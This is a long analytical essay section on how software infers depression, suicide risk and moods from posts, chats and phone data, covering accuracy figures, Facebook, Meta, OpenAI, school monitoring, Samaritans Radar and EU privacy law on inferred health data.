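People make mistakes too, so a fair verdict on software needs a human comparison. The Instagram study took its comparison from a review in which 42% of family doctors' unaided depression diagnoses were right, among patients of whom about 22% were depressed. The odds of depression rose from 0.28 before a diagnosis to 0.72 after it, so the diagnosis multiplied them by about 2.6. This makes it possible to compare doctors with the Facebook model and the PHQ-9 at the same base rate:

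| Source of the flag | Multiplies the odds by | Chance of depression after a flag, at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook model | 1.8 | 16% |
| Family doctor without a questionnaire | 2.6 | 22% |
| PHQ-9 score of 10 or more | 5.7 | 39% |

Doctors do somewhat better than the model, and a short questionnaire does much better than both. These figures are rough because they assume that each error rate would stay the same in a new group. The study also tested the Facebook model against diagnoses that doctors had entered in the records, so it could not have shown the model to be better than doctors at spotting depression.

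In *Then and Now*, an annotator looked for signs of depression using only people's posts, as a model would. For the first period, the annotator saw signs in 164 of 215 people in the depressed group and 15 of 83 in the comparison group. A positive judgment would therefore multiply the odds of depression by about 4.2, more than a family doctor's would. But this isn't a fair comparison with the doctors, because a model had already picked out each person's most revealing tweets, and the annotator automatically counted any mention of a diagnosis as strong evidence. When two other people judged some of the same cases, agreement was only fair to moderate, at 0.44 to 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

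Friends and relatives have the advantage of seeing someone offline. On personality, though, language models given people's recorded thoughts often came closer to those people's self-ratings than friends or family did. It is unknown whether the same is true of depression. A friend can also ask how someone is, which may matter more than being good at reading signs.

### More traces and more time

Developers often reply that weak signals will add up, and that software can combine posts with sleep, movement and messages and follow each person for months. The first part of this reply is sound in principle. If one trace separates depressed from non-depressed people by d standard deviations, the average of n equally good traces separates them by

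D = d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two traces. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0, and 13 or 14 traces as informative as the Facebook posts would bring sensitivity and specificity to 0.90.

But the errors are probably correlated. When Omar goes on holiday, he posts less, sleeps at odd hours and stops calling his friends, so all three traces become misleading at once. If ρ is 0.3, D cannot exceed 0.70/√0.3, or about 1.28, however many traces the software adds. Sensitivity and specificity would then stay below 0.74, and at a 10% base rate about three-quarters of the flags would still be false.

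In the few direct tests, combining traces has done little to improve predictions. O'Dea and colleagues' best model for a single kind of writing, which also used clinical and demographic information, explained 8% of the variation in depression scores. Their model that combined all eight kinds without that information also explained 8%. In the large study of mood-tracking app users, location and step counts likewise added almost nothing to demographic data. A model that could interpret the traces together, instead of adding up scores, might do better. But it would still miss some things, because even many kind messages don't reveal whether the recipient felt supported.

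Following one person over time has a stronger case, because it compares the person with their own past. It doesn't matter that Ruth uses "I" more than Omar if the software looks only for changes in how Ruth writes. Such changes are informative, as the service-industry workers' essays showed. *EmoTrack* (2026) cites a 12-week study that classified the course of illness in 229 patients with major depression. Adding measures of change over time raised accuracy from below 50% to 61%. It also cites a year-long study in which earlier PHQ-9 scores were the most important predictors of later deterioration. That finding supports asking people repeatedly more than it supports reading their traces.

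*EmoTrack* estimates depression scores from the text of successive sessions. When a person's score had not changed, giving the model a memory of the previous session reduced its error by 9% on one dataset and 6% on another. When the score had shifted by five points or more, which is when a warning would be most useful, memory increased the error by 2% and 3%.

*Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?* (Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues, 2018) tested leading methods on phone and social media data collected over time. Under realistic conditions, they barely beat the simplest guesses. Later sensor studies have mostly found the same, especially for people who were not in the training data.

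Repeated checks also increase the chance of a false alarm. If an app with a specificity of 0.90 checks a healthy person every two weeks, and its errors are unrelated from one check to the next, it has a 94% chance of raising at least one false alarm within a year. With a specificity of 0.99, the chance is still 23%. If the errors are related, fewer people get false alarms, but those people get them repeatedly.

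## Who makes these inferences and what harm has followed

Researchers usually publish their error rates, but the companies, schools and employers that run similar software on far more people rarely do. Most of what outsiders know about these organizations' practices therefore comes from company announcements, leaked documents, lawsuits, surveys and a few police reports, some of which are much stronger evidence than others.

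### Facebook's News Feed experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of 689,003 people based on the emotional words in their friends' posts. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described the experiment in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. The word-counting program LIWC marked a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from the matching list. Each time people in one group loaded the feed, Facebook omitted each positive post with a probability of 10% to 90%, depending on the user. It omitted negative posts for a second group in the same way, and omitted posts at random for control groups.

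People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, a drop of 0.1 percentage points, and slightly more negative ones. Users wrote about 200 words each that week, so the drop amounts to one fewer positive word for every five people. A randomly chosen person from the group that saw fewer positive posts would have a lower share of positive words than a randomly chosen person from its control group about 50.6% of the time.

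Kramer and colleagues concluded that emotions spread through the network without people noticing. Counting emotion words can't establish that, because word counts on Facebook mostly don't match what people report feeling, as Kross and colleagues later found. Users may just have matched the tone of what they had read. Kramer and colleagues defended the tiny effect by pointing to Facebook's size, since even the smallest effect would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a fair point about totals, but it doesn't show that anyone felt noticeably worse.

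The stronger complaint was about consent. Kramer and colleagues treated acceptance of Facebook's Data Use Policy as informed consent, and Cornell University's ethics board decided that the study was outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In July 2014 the journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. Verma accepted that US rules on human research did not bind a private company, but worried that Facebook may not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. Kramer, who worked at Facebook, replied that the research was meant to improve the service, not to upset anyone, according to CBS News' *Facebook Screens Posts For Suicide Risk, And Health Experts Have Concerns*.

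### Teenagers' moods and advertisers

In May 2017 the newspaper *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document about young people's feelings. The 23-page document covered users as young as 14, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Created A Report That Described How Advertisers Could Target Insecure Teenagers*. Facebook's algorithms analysed what they posted and whom they interacted with to work out when they felt "worthless", "stressed" or a "failure", and the document described how advertisers could reach them when they needed "a confidence boost". The data came from more than six million young people, according to Cabulea's *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (2017).

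Facebook replied in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting* (2017) that it offered no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said the analysis used anonymous, aggregated data, was meant to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and had never been used to target adverts. It also admitted that the research had not gone through the company's review process.

The dispute returned in April 2025, when Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, testified to a US Senate subcommittee. In *Questions for the Record for Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2025), she alleged that the company systematically identified teenagers in a fragile emotional state and sold advertisers access to them. In a letter to the company, Grassley (2025), the Republican senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, cited her most specific example, that if a girl deleted a selfie,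 advertisers would show her weight-loss supplements and beauty products.

Her written answers cite Facebook's 2016 marketing research on appealing to people's emotions and a patent application for inferring personality traits, including emotional stability, from users' communications. Neither document shows that an advert ever reached a teenager because she was sad, and companies patent many things they never build.

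Internal messages that Grassley published show that executives were less certain in private than the company was in public. Joel Kaplan, then head of global public policy, asked whether the company really couldn't confirm that it didn't target "on the basis of insecurity or how someone is feeling". "That's correct, unfortunately," replied Rob Sherman, then deputy chief privacy officer. This exchange doesn't establish that the company did target people this way. An advertising system that learns from clicks could also have shown ads for some products more often to unhappy teenagers without any employee choosing that.

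| Claim | Support | Company's position |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook analysed young people's posts for signs of insecurity | The leaked document | Confirms an analysis of how people express themselves, using anonymous, aggregated data |
| Facebook shared the research with an advertiser | The company's own statement | Says it was to help marketers understand users |
| Advertisers could reach individual teenagers by mood | Wynn-Williams's allegation; the internal messages leave it open | Denies it |

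Meta, formerly Facebook, has kept pointing to its 2017 denial. In July 2025 it sent Grassley's staff research decks that were already public, along with its updated policy on requests for new targeting categories. According to a senators' letter carried by Capitol Releases, Meta has not questioned the accuracy of the messages. In September 2025 the senators added to the evidence a draft presentation of a 2014 Facebook study of 1,000 people aged 13 to 24. *Blackburn, Grassley, Hawley Demand Answers on Meta’s Emotional Targeting of Children* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025) describes the study, which examined which emotional triggers make young people share material from brands. This looks like ordinary market research and is much weaker evidence than the messages.

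Grassley was still asking for a full answer in July 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). The $17 billion settlement reported in PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) ended a trial about teenage addiction to social media, so it does not resolve the allegation about moods.

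### Facebook's suicide alerts

Facebook openly infers which users are at risk of suicide and acts on those inferences. After several people streamed their suicides on Facebook Live in early 2017, the company stepped up its use of software to scan posts, comments and videos. The signals include friends' comments such as "Are you OK?" and "Can I help?" Posts that score high, or that other users report, go to human reviewers. If a reviewer thinks the danger is imminent, Facebook calls the police or another emergency service, which visits the person to see whether they are safe (a "wellness check").

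These calls have become far more common. Facebook announced in 2017 that its system had prompted over 100 wellness checks in one month, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2018). Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, wrote in November 2018 that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals in the previous year. All three figures count calls or visits, so they don't show how many of the people were in danger.

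The New York Times obtained four police reports for *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (2018). In Rock Hill, South Carolina, Facebook gave police the location of a man streaming a suicide attempt. Two other callers had reported him but didn't know where he was. In Mashpee, Massachusetts, Facebook called almost an hour after another police department had raised the alarm, and the man had already died. In Macon, Georgia, officers had found the teenager before Facebook called.

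The fourth report came from Ohio, where a woman had posted that she was walking home and would kill herself when she got there. She told the officer who found her that she had no suicidal thoughts. He said she had to go to a hospital, voluntarily or in custody, and drove her there for an evaluation.

Three of the four people were streaming an attempt and the fourth had announced one, so none of these cases tested whether software can detect subtle signs. The woman's denial does not prove the alarm was false, since people in danger may well deny it to a police officer. But the Ohio report documents how much force can follow a Facebook post. The same system prompted a police visit to a young man's home in Mumbai, according to *AI-based Suicide Alerts and Self-harm Surveillance*, and Indian police have legal power to authorise involuntary psychiatric intervention.

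Facebook told *The New York Times* that, for privacy reasons, it did not track what happened after its calls. Without that information, nobody can calculate how many visits were justified. Software alone would cause many pointless visits for each justified one. Human review should improve that ratio, but nobody knows by how much. The US Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, studies the results of its programme, which scans veterans' medical records for suicide risk and offers appointments to those at high risk. Preliminary findings showed fewer deaths among veterans in the programme than among others, though the two groups may have differed in other ways.

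Facebook also gave users no way to opt out of its suicide detection, short of not posting or deleting their accounts. It left out the European Union because of data protection law there. In 2019 Ian Barnett, a biostatistician, and John Torous, the psychiatrist whose team defined digital phenotyping, called for outside review and informed consent, as in clinical research. Facebook replied, according to CBS News, that spotting posts with suicidal content does not amount to collecting health data, because the technology doesn't measure a person's overall risk or mental health. That distinction is hard to maintain once a reviewer has sent police to someone's home, since the decision rests on a judgement about the person's state of mind.

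Mason Marks, a health law scholar, went further in *Why Less Suicide Prediction on Social Media Is More* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), arguing that Facebook's calls exposed users to warrantless searches, violent confrontations with police and worse mental health, and that the company should do less of this monitoring. These are plausible dangers of sending police to someone in distress. The four reports include one forced hospital visit and no shootings or arrests, but four reports are far too few to show how often such things happen.

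### Chatbot companies

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis (losing touch with reality) or mania in a given week (Raicu, *About Chatbot Psychosis*), and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal intent (The Star, 2025). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages correspond to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

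Even a small error rate can distort an estimate of something this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users would add false flags for about 0.1% of all users, more than the entire 0.07% estimate. The figures are also based on conversations rather than diagnoses. A novelist writing a manic character could be mistaken for a manic user, and many people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot.

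OpenAI gave the figures while explaining changes to the model. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it said that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of its own standards. That reduction measures the chatbot's answers, not their effect on users. OpenAI could not have produced the estimates unless it could search its users' conversations for signs of mental illness.

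Meta (2025) announced that, from 16 December 2025, it would use what people say to its AI features to help choose the posts and adverts they see. More than a billion people a month were using its assistant, Meta AI. The Independent's *Meta to target ads based on your conversations with its AI chatbot* (2025) reported that users could not opt out, and that the policy did not apply in the United Kingdom, the European Union or South Korea.

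Meta says it won't use conversations about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and several other sensitive subjects for advertising, according to *Meta to use AI chat data from 1 billion+ users* (afaqs!, 2025). *Your chats with Meta AI will start affecting what ads you see* (TechRadar) points out that people define "sensitive" differently and that software will misclassify some conversations. If Ines asks how to treat depression, a filter should easily recognise a health question. If she asks for films to watch at 4 a.m., recipes for one and ways to get out of a football match, the filter may treat each question as harmless, although together they could suggest how she is doing. No outsider has published a test of the filter.

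Meta has been sending more of its inferences about distress to other people. In February 2026, Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026) introduced alerts for repeated searches about suicide or self-harm on Instagram. In July the company extended them to conversations with Meta AI, for parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. Software flags a chat, a person reviews it, and if the meaning is ambiguous, Meta tells the parent. The company accepts that some parents will be warned without cause, and calls this the right starting point. A needless alert may only worry a family for an evening, but it could do a teenager much more harm if their problems are at home. Meta is also building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation suggests an imminent suicide.

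Character.ai, which runs chatbots that play characters and companions, filed for bankruptcy protection in mid-October 2026. Phillips warns in *The Ticker Tape* that its store of intimate conversations, some with very young users, may be sold or licensed, though this has not happened. Phillips also describes two lawsuits. Kentucky's attorney general accuses Character.ai of subjecting children to an uncontrolled experiment, and California's made a similar allegation against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. Both lawsuits concern how the products treat users, not the accuracy of inferences.

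### Data brokers and health apps

Joanne Kim of Duke University contacted 37 data brokers to find out how easily a stranger could buy information on Americans' mental health. Kim reports in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Americans' Mental Health Data* (2023) that 26 replied and 11 were willing to sell. The data covered conditions such as depression, anxiety, insomnia and attention disorders, and some brokers offered names and postal addresses. One broker quoted $275 for 5,000 aggregated counts of mental health records, and others wanted $75,000 or more for a year's access.

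The study documents a market in which sellers showed little concern about who was buying, but it can't show how accurate the records were. A broker's list of "people with depression" might come from prescriptions, an online quiz or a guess based on shopping. For the people listed, a wrong entry could be as damaging as a correct one and harder to discover.

Customers of the online therapy service BetterHelp had told it that they wanted therapy, so it did not need to infer this. In March 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, accused the company of promising privacy while giving customers' email addresses, IP addresses and answers from its sign-up questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising firm Criteo. These companies could use the data to find BetterHelp's customers, and people like them, and show them adverts. BetterHelp agreed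 to pay $7.8 million. It said that it was not admitting wrongdoing by settling, that such advertising was standard in the industry, and that it had never shared clinical data from therapy sessions.

Even by BetterHelp's own description, an advertising company could learn that a named account holder had looked for therapy. That fact reveals more about a person than most models in the research literature do. A depression model that uses Facebook posts has to infer from words such as "I" and "hospital" what people disclose directly on a sign-up form.

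*Politico* reported in January 2022 that Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people in crisis by text message, had shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had set up to sell customer service software. The charity defended the arrangement, saying the data identified nobody, but ended it within days.

### Schools and employers

Many American schools use software that scans what pupils write, search for and store on school accounts and devices. Companies such as Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly sell it partly as a way to identify suicidal pupils in time to help them. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that Gaggle's software raised about 1,200 alerts over ten months in Lawrence, Kansas, and that school officials judged nearly two-thirds of them to be non-issues. More than 200 were false alarms set off by homework.

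One useful alert in three is a better rate than most of the models that analyse posts would achieve among the general public. But Gaggle also looks for violence, drugs and bullying, so the figure doesn't measure how well it detects distress. The district's count also leaves out the pupils the software missed. Schools and vendors reply that saving a few lives outweighs many needless conversations with a counsellor. They may be right, but Ayer and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found in 2023 that hardly any research had tested whether such software prevents suicide.

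The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, asked pupils and teachers about the effects of school monitoring software in its 2022 survey, *Hidden Harms*. At schools with monitoring, 44% of teachers said they knew of pupils whom police had contacted because of it. Among lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender pupils, 29% said the software had led to them or someone they knew being outed. The share who were outed themselves is probably smaller, because the question included people they knew, but so many reports suggest that such outings are not very rare.

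Employers monitor staff too, mostly for productivity. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. Monitoring had no relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a weak one with stress (0.11). Few of these systems tried to read moods, so the effects of emotion monitoring remain largely unmeasured. In recruitment, HireVue, which sells software for video interviews, used to score candidates partly on their facial expressions. Privacy campaigners filed a complaint about the company with the Federal Trade Commission in 2019. In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis, saying it had added little to what the company could learn from candidates' words.

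### Five kinds of harm

These cases involve different harms, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

| Harm | Best evidence | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure: others learn about a person's state | BetterHelp's sharing of customer data; pupils' reports of outing | Hardly any traced cases of a lost job or insurance policy |
| Wrongful labelling | False alarms in Lawrence | No large platform publishes a false alarm rate |
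| Manipulation at vulnerable moments | The leaked Facebook document | No public test of adverts timed to a person's mood |
| Self-censorship | Surveys of pupils | Relies on what pupils say about themselves |
| Inferences about people who never consented | Friends in donated Instagram archives; relatives in phone data | Nobody has followed up what happened to them |

Exposure does harm even if no employer ever sees the data, because people lose control over who knows. For many of those affected, that loss is harm enough, but it is hard to put a monetary value on. Cases may be missing from the first row because a job applicant who loses out because of a bought list is unlikely to hear about the list.

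Claims about manipulation assume that knowing someone's state makes it easier to sell to them, but the best-known evidence concerns lasting traits. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion*, Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) showed adverts to 3.5 million Facebook users, chosen by Likes associated with extraversion or openness. Adverts that matched the trait brought up to 40% more clicks and 50% more purchases than adverts that didn't. In the campaign for a beauty retailer, though, only about 390 of 3.1 million people bought something. Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that Facebook's own system chose which users in each group saw which advert, so the people who saw matching adverts may have differed in other ways from those who didn't.

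Later studies of whether personal information makes language models more persuasive have had mixed results. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages tailored to each reader's personal details, and found them no more persuasive than its untailored ones. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given a few facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than human debaters; without those facts, it was about as persuasive as they were. The studies suggest that the gain from personal information depends heavily on the setting.

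None of these experiments used moods. Mood may matter, since people whom Kelly and Sharot made feel worse went on to choose more negative web pages. But choosing a web page is different from buying a product, and a seller would first have to detect the mood, which software does poorly unless the person is describing it. It is therefore unproven that companies can reliably exploit a bad mood. Adverts can still cause harm without being more persuasive. If Paul has a gambling problem and sees a betting advert on the night he feels worst, he may lose more money than he would on another night, even if he is no more likely to click on it.

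Monitoring may also change what people write. In a 2021 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, 58% of pupils agreed that they don't share their true thoughts or ideas online because someone may be monitoring them, and 80% said they were more careful about what they searched for. People may exaggerate their own caution, and a little caution on a school laptop is fine. But it is worrying if a pupil stops searching for help with self-harm. The software can't detect searches that the pupil no longer makes, so monitoring may suppress the signals it was bought to find.

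People cannot opt out of appearing in other people's data. The friends in the Instagram study and the relatives in the phone study had no say in what data the models analyzed, but those inferences stayed with researchers. Companies that analyze whole inboxes and photo libraries face the same problem with millions of people and have no practical way to ask them all for consent.

### Detection that nobody asked for

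There are still serious reasons to look for signs of distress. According to In-Mind, nearly a billion people have a mental illness in any year, and those who get treatment early tend to suffer less. Family doctors miss many cases. Some people in distress also want someone to notice. A woman named Raimundo told The Ringer (2017) that she had posted about feeling suicidal and that a friend had reported the post to Facebook. Nobody from the company contacted her, which hurt her. In Rock Hill, Facebook knew where to find a man who was attempting suicide when two worried callers did not.

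These arguments support different practices. The Rock Hill case supports passing on a person's location when an emergency is already obvious, which takes hardly any inference. Raimundo's experience supports responding when a friend raises the alarm. The number of people with a mental illness supports screening only if a flag leads to treatment, and there seems to be no published trial in which unrequested alerts based on people's posts led to treatment.

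Consent removes much of the difficulty. Someone with bipolar disorder can ask an app to track their sleep and calls and to warn them, and perhaps a sister, if the pattern changes. The user chose the app, knows why the warning came and can switch it off, so a false alarm does little harm. Marks, in *Medical Versus Social AI Based Suicide Prediction*, recommends something similar for social media: let people opt in or out, and link predictions only to "soft touch" help, presumably offers of support rather than police visits. But the people in most danger may never opt in. Facebook staff defend the company's approach on different grounds. In *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, Gomes de Andrade, Pawson and colleagues (2018) argue that hearing from people who care is among the best ways to prevent suicide, and that Facebook is uniquely placed to connect people in distress with those who care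 about them.

In October 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a British helpline for people in distress, launched Samaritans Radar, an app for Twitter. Anyone could sign up, and the app then scanned the tweets of every account that person followed for phrases such as "hate myself" and "tired of being alone". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and advice on offering support. The person who wrote the tweet got no notice that the app was scanning their tweets or that it had sent an alert.

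Samaritans argued, correctly, that the tweets were public and that the app only drew attention to messages friends might otherwise miss. But many people with mental health problems used Twitter to talk to others who understood, and they objected at once. According to Mental Health Today's *Facebook 'robot' moderators deployed on suicide watch*, such an app felt like surveillance to many of them and invited strangers, well-meaning or not, to join painful conversations with uninformed advice. A subscriber could be a worried friend, but equally a bully or a violent former partner, who would get an email whenever their target was at their lowest.

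Samaritans suspended the app after nine days, apologised to anyone it had distressed, and closed it permanently in March 2015. Some of the criticism concerned accuracy, since people use phrases like "hate myself" as jokes. But a perfectly accurate detector would have made the worst problem worse, because it would have reliably alerted bullies when their targets were distressed. The charity had asked for consent only from the people receiving alerts, even though the people whose tweets were monitored bore the risk.

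Reversing that would have been simple. Ruth could sign up herself, name Lena and Omar as the friends to alert, and remove either of them at any time. Messages from people she had chosen would also be closer to the kind of contact Facebook's staff describe. The drawback is that far fewer people would have joined, and some of those most in need would have stayed out. But Samaritans could at least have asked the friends of those who did join whether the alerts had helped.

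## What the law protects

The tweets that Samaritans Radar scanned were public, but its guesses about who was in distress were information that nobody had posted. Privacy law developed around facts that people hand over, such as a diagnosis on an insurance form. How well it protects people from such software depends on whether it treats an inferred mental state like a disclosed one. European Union law mostly does so for illnesses but not for passing feelings. In the United States, the law varies by state.

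### Health data in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person, including opinions and guesses. A company needs a legal ground to use such data. The most flexible ground, "legitimate interests", lets it use the data without asking the person, provided that its reasons outweigh the person's interests. Article 9 bars companies from using special categories of data, such as religion, sexual orientation and health (including mental health), unless an exception applies. For an app or an advertiser, the exception is normally the person's explicit consent.

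If Ines types "I have depression" into a form, her answer is plainly health data. The Court of Justice of the EU has considered three cases involving data from which sensitive information could only be inferred.

Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian ethics commission that published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. According to Baker McKenzie's *Sensitive data under the CJEU's spotlight*, the Court ruled that such names are special-category data because a reader can deduce someone's sexual orientation from them. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* interprets the ruling as covering any personal data liable to reveal a sensitive fact indirectly.

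In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice applied the same idea to browsing in Case C-252/21. Meta uses cookies and embedded buttons to collect data on people's visits to other companies' websites, and links that data to their Facebook accounts. The Court held that this is special-category processing if the sites relate to a sensitive subject and the data can reveal something sensitive about the user or anyone else (*CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, EU Fundamental Rights Agency).

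Meta also could not rely on the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public", because visiting a website doesn't make the visit public. Clicking a Like button makes the click public in this sense only if the user had knowingly chosen to show such clicks to everyone. The Likes that Kosinski and colleagues analysed were public by default, which would not meet that test.

The third case was about how certain the deduction has to be. A German pharmacist sold non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and a competitor sued because customers had not consented to the use of their health data. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, pointed out that people often buy such medicines to keep in a cupboard or for someone else, according to HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*. He proposed asking whether the order allowed a conclusion about the customer's health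 with some degree of certainty. The Court disagreed and ruled that it is enough that the medicine is probably for the customer, so the pharmacist needs explicit consent, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-21/23* (2024).

The rule also applies whether or not the data are accurate, as Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundekartellamt* notes. Most flags from depression models would be wrong, and a company could otherwise argue that such poor guesses reveal nothing about anyone's health. British guidance is more open to that argument. Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* quotes the UK regulator's view that "it depends on how certain that inference is". If certainty were the only test, people would have the least protection from the least accurate models, even though a job applicant wrongly labelled as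 depressed can still lose the job. Under the regulator's guidance on AI, it also matters whether the organisation is drawing the inference deliberately, which partly avoids this problem.

### Moods and unlabelled patterns

Article 9 protects data about health but not data about feelings. If a company deduces that Ines is lonely tonight, the result is personal data but probably not health data, so the company can try to rely on legitimate interests. "Stressed" and "sleeping badly" fall between the two. The leaked Facebook document described teenagers who felt "worthless" or like a "failure", and neither word is a diagnosis. This leaves a gap in protection, because a seller looking for a vulnerable moment may care more about tonight's mood than about an illness.

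Another problem is software that never records the sensitive fact. An advertising system might learn that people who browse at 3 a.m. often buy sleeping tablets, without storing the word "insomnia". The Meta ruling concerned visits to sites with an obvious connection to a sensitive subject. Individual films and takeaway recipes have no such connection, even if someone's whole history of them suggests depression. The Court could extend its reasoning to such histories, but then nearly every log of behaviour would be health data. A JD Supra article, *Is everything sensitive data*, raised this problem after the Lithuanian case.

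### An attempt to exclude deduced data

In November 2025, the European Commission came close to reversing these rulings while preparing the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU data and AI law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as a way to cut companies' compliance costs. A leaked draft kept special protection only for data that directly reveal a sensitive fact. According to PYMNTS, it excluded anything derived through an "intellectual operation involving comparison, cross-referencing, collation or deduction".

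The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research organisation, gave an example. A courier company tracks its employees' work phones and notices that one of them visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company could deduce an illness and record it for use in promotion decisions, without the special protection the fact would have had if the employee had disclosed it.

The European Commission dropped a proposed change to the scope of sensitive data under the GDPR before publishing its Digital Omnibus package (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*). Anu Talus, who chairs the board of European data protection authorities, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

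The published proposal has a different exception, for sensitive data that end up in an AI system by accident and would take disproportionate effort to remove. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, argues that this exception would weaken protection for both stated and inferred facts. A compromise text from May 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), narrowed it. The exception would no longer cover what users type into a chatbot, or any system that needs sensitive data for its purpose, such as a depression detector. Companies would also have to stop the leftover data from being used to infer outputs. These changes answer much of EDRi's objection, but rules about leftover data do not address a language model's ability to deduce a stranger's depression from general knowledge, without having kept anyone's diagnosis.

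None of this is law yet. The member states' governments agreed their position in the Council on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, and that the European Parliament was due to settle its own in February 2027. That date now looks doubtful because, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, the Parliament has paused its talks over divisions in its largest political group.

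### Asking what a company has deduced

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. This includes inferences as well as facts they disclosed, so someone can in principle ask an advertising firm whether it has labelled them as depressed. People also have a separate right to move their data to another service, but it covers only data they provided, and the EU's data protection authorities have said that this excludes inferences.

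In practice, Ines would struggle to know whom to ask, because she may never have heard of the firm. She also couldn't describe the label, so she would have to request everything.

In March 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on the case of an Austrian resident who had signed up for the newsletter of a German optician, Brillen Rottler, and asked for his data 13 days later. The optician argued that he made a habit of this to claim compensation. Under the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a company may refuse a request made only to set up such a claim. Inside Privacy's *EU court defines limits to the GDPR right of access* adds that even a first request can be excessive. The ruling should have little effect on people who really want to know what a company has deduced about them.

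The Digital Omnibus could go further. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who use the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data, and described overly broad requests as excessive. This would have particularly hurt people looking for inferences they don't know about, because they have to ask broadly. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the EU's data protection bodies replied that refusal should depend on an abusive intention. The Council's May text used the same test. People can have good reasons other than privacy for requesting their data. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. A study by the European Trade Union Institute, reported in November 2026 on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page, concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights.

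### Emotions at work and in school

The EU's AI Act bans some inferences outright. Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, even with their consent, except for medical or safety reasons.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, which come from a person's body or behaviour, such as facial expressions, voice or posture. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply that definition to the ban, as the law firm Freshfields explains, so the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from other data. Under the guidelines, typing rhythm is biometric but written text is not, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

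An employer that times a worker's keystrokes to work out when they are stressed breaks the ban, but one that has a language model read the worker's messages for the same purpose does not. The ban therefore allows the more informative method. Studies of typing have found weak and inconsistent links with depression, while language models can follow people's moods fairly well when the writing is about how they feel.

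One argument for leaving text out of the ban is that people choose their words but can hardly control their typing rhythm or facial muscles. Another is that a ban covering text might catch a filter that sorts angry emails from customers. But Ruth chose her words to arrange a meeting, not to report her mood, and a ban could exempt the email filter by applying only to employers who analyse their own staff. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could still read the ban more broadly.

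The guidelines settle several other cases:

| Use | Under the ban |
|---|---|
| Call centre analyses its employees' voices for anger | Prohibited |
| Call centre analyses its customers' voices | Allowed |
| University uses emotion recognition in admission tests | Prohibited |
| Software detects fatigue in pilots to prevent accidents | Allowed, because fatigue is a physical state |
| Employer uses biometric software to look for burnout or depression | Prohibited, because general wellbeing is not a medical reason |

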